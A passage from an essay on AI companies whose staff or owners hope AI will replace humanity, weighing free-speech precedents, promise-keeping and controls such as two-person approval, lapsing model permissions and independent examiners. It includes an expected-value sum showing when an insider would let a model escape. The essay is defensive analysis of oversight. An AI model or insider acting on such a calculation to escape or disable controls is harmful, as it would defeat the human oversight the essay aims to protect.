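The researcher who neglects a safeguard is the simplest case. *Brandenburg* does not apply because he hasn't said anything, and the right to free speech does not protect neglect. His employer can discipline him without knowing why he did it, just as it would discipline a lazy colleague. The reason matters when the company decides what to do next, because more sleep or training might prevent another lapse by a tired researcher, but someone who skipped the safeguard on principle may do it again.

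The executive has gone beyond holding a view, because he hires people, spends money and sets targets to bring about what he believes in. He even meets the *Yates* requirement in one respect, by urging people to do something. He isn't inciting lawless action, though, since building advanced AI is lawful in most places. The *Witt* test gives a perverse result, because once the company has adopted succession as its aim, the executive is doing his duty, and an engineer who objects is the one whose beliefs impair her work. The test depends on how the company defines each job, so it protects the public only if job descriptions include a duty to the public.

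Acting on a view is not always wrong, as when a vegan opens a vegan restaurant. Critics of the executive therefore need to say what is wrong with his aim or methods, for example that the public has not agreed to the risk. They could then ask for a law against building systems that could overpower people, like the one Yoshua Bengio suggested, which would also apply to the executive's rivals.

Most of these tests have to be applied by someone with authority over the person. The Secretary of Defense had that authority over Robel, as a judge does over jurors and a commander does over soldiers. A company's controlling owner might only have posted something like Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, but nobody in the company can question him, require a promise from him or move him to other duties. Only a legislature can regulate him, and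 a law about what owners do would also apply to those who never post anything.

### Whether a successionist's promise is worth anything

A company could avoid judging beliefs by requiring the same promises from everyone in a position of control. One objection is that successionists would sign and then break their promises. John Locke was wrong to make this claim about atheists, but some successionists might have a strong reason to break theirs.

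The earlier calculations about safety testing show who they would be. As before, an engineer thinks an AI has probability *q* of being a worthy successor, in which case its future would be worth *W* times humanity's. Suppose the AI will replace humanity if and only if he lets it escape. If humanity's future is worth 1, then by his estimates the expected gain from letting it escape is *qW* − 1. If *q* is 0.1 and *W* is 5, the result is −0.5, so he wouldn't want to break his promise. Scott Alexander would probably get a negative answer too.

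If *q* is 0.5 and *W* is 3, the result is 0.5, or half the value of the whole human future. Compared with that, a broken promise, a lost job or a prison sentence counts for almost nothing. Someone who decided by this sum alone would therefore break his promise, and a heavier penalty would hardly change the result. The risk of losing other people's trust gives a calculating person a good reason to keep most promises, but only a weak one here, because after human replacement he would have no colleagues left whose trust he needed.

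A successionist's promise is worth something if he thinks promises bind him even when breaking them would do more good, and many successionists may think so. Most people don't steal from a rich neighbor to give to charity, even if they believe the charity would use the money better. But a promise is worth little from a successionist who always does whatever he thinks will do the most good.

The same problem arises with people who fear human extinction. An engineer convinced that sabotaging a rival laboratory would save humanity could make the same calculation and reach an even clearer answer, since he would see no worthy successor to offset the loss of humanity. A company can't trust his promise either. The danger comes from anyone who would break his word when the stakes seem high enough, so it would be misleading to describe it as a defect in successionists.

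Asking people to sign a promise won't identify those who would let a model escape, since they would also be willing to lie on a form. The promise mostly screens out people who are honest enough to refuse, which has some value. Someone who knows she could not bring herself to shut down a model she admired can say so when asked to sign, and ask for different work. She will do that only if the company moves her without blame or loss of pay.

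Promises also help after something has gone wrong. The researcher who neglected a safeguard might argue that nobody had told him it was compulsory, or that his employer was really punishing him for his opinions. If he and all his colleagues had signed the same specific promise, the company could point to the breach and leave his opinions out of it. This would also be fairer to him, because he would know in advance what he could be fired for.

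Requiring a promise can also give officials an excuse to examine beliefs. George Anastaplo applied to practice law in Illinois after the Second World War. He told his examiners that people have a right to revolution against a tyrannical government, roughly what the Declaration of Independence says. They then asked whether he was a Communist, and he refused on principle to answer. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *In re Anastaplo* (1961), the examiners described his views as "strongly libertarian" and compatible with those of many patriotic Americans. Illinois still refused to admit him, and its highest court justified the questions partly by the need to determine whether he could take the lawyer's oath "in good conscience". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal by five votes to four.

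An AI company could slide in the same direction by first asking everyone to promise to follow its shutdown rules, then refusing to accept the promise from anyone who had written in praise of worthy successors. To avoid this, it would have to take each promise at face value until the person's conduct, or a plain statement like the safety lead's, gave it reason to doubt. A rare liar could still get through, so the company shouldn't rely on any single person's promise to prevent a catastrophe.

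### Rules that bind everyone

A company can instead arrange its work so that no one person can do something irreversible. The US Air Force does this in its missile launch centers, where two officers have to turn their keys together. It still screens both officers, but it doesn't have to rely on either one alone. A laboratory could require two people to approve before anyone copies a model's weights, releases a model, or switches off a safeguard. Its systems would have to enforce the requirement, because a saboteur could ignore a written policy.

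This approach fits Warren's demand for "less drastic" means better than any test of belief does, and it gives nobody a reason to hide an opinion. The constitutional rule in *Robel* does not apply to private companies, but its moral point does, since a company has little excuse for burdening people's beliefs when it can get the same protection without doing so.

In the invented laboratory, successionists were a tenth of the staff, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing a catastrophic act, against 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. If the same odds apply to knowingly helping a saboteur, a successionist is ten times as likely as a colleague to be a willing accomplice. If the company picks the second person at random, the chance that they would knowingly help is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00019, or roughly 1 in 5,300.

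But people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. If the second person signs one request in ten without looking, a saboteur has about a 10% chance of getting through, more than 500 times the chance of finding an accomplice. Excluding every successionist from the pool would reduce that 10% by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. If approvers missed only one request in 100, it would fall to about 1%. The company would therefore gain far more from making its checks careful than from asking approvers what they believe.

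The calculation holds only if the saboteur cannot choose his partner. If he could, he would look for a friend who shared his hopes, and he might persuade someone who would never have acted alone. The company should therefore pick the second approver, preferably from another team. The calculation also fails if most of a laboratory's senior staff want AI to replace humanity, because two approvers who share a bias are a weaker check on each other than it implies.

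Requiring two people's approval does not help with omissions. The safety lead who lets a worthy successor continue doesn't ask for anyone's approval, because she does nothing. A company can make some omissions harmless by changing what happens when people do nothing. If a model could run only for a day at a time, and two people had to renew its permission, failing to act would shut it down. Any one person should be able to stop a model, even though starting or releasing it takes two. Under these rules, a cautious employee like Major Hering can refuse to go ahead without breaking a promise, and someone who hopes for a successor can't bring one about by doing nothing.

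Companies will find these rules expensive because permissions that lapse overnight would interrupt long experiments, and a single nervous employee could halt an important product. Staff who care about speed will press for exceptions, and managers who reward speed may grant them. Rules also can't replace judgement about strange test results, though comparing several reviewers' assessments of the same results would help.

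The controlling owner is the hardest person to bind, since he can rewrite the rules or replace whoever enforces them. If he appoints both approvers and can dismiss them, he effectively controls both approvals. The second approval would have to come from someone he can't remove, which in practice probably means an independent examiner required by law. A legislature could impose this requirement on every owner of a sufficiently dangerous model, whatever the owner's opinions, so it would avoid the fault that the Supreme Court found in the statutes used against Archie Brown and Eugene Robel. The examiner would have the same reason to stop an owner who wanted AI to replace humanity as one who only wanted to beat a rival to market, and so wouldn't need to know the owner's motive.
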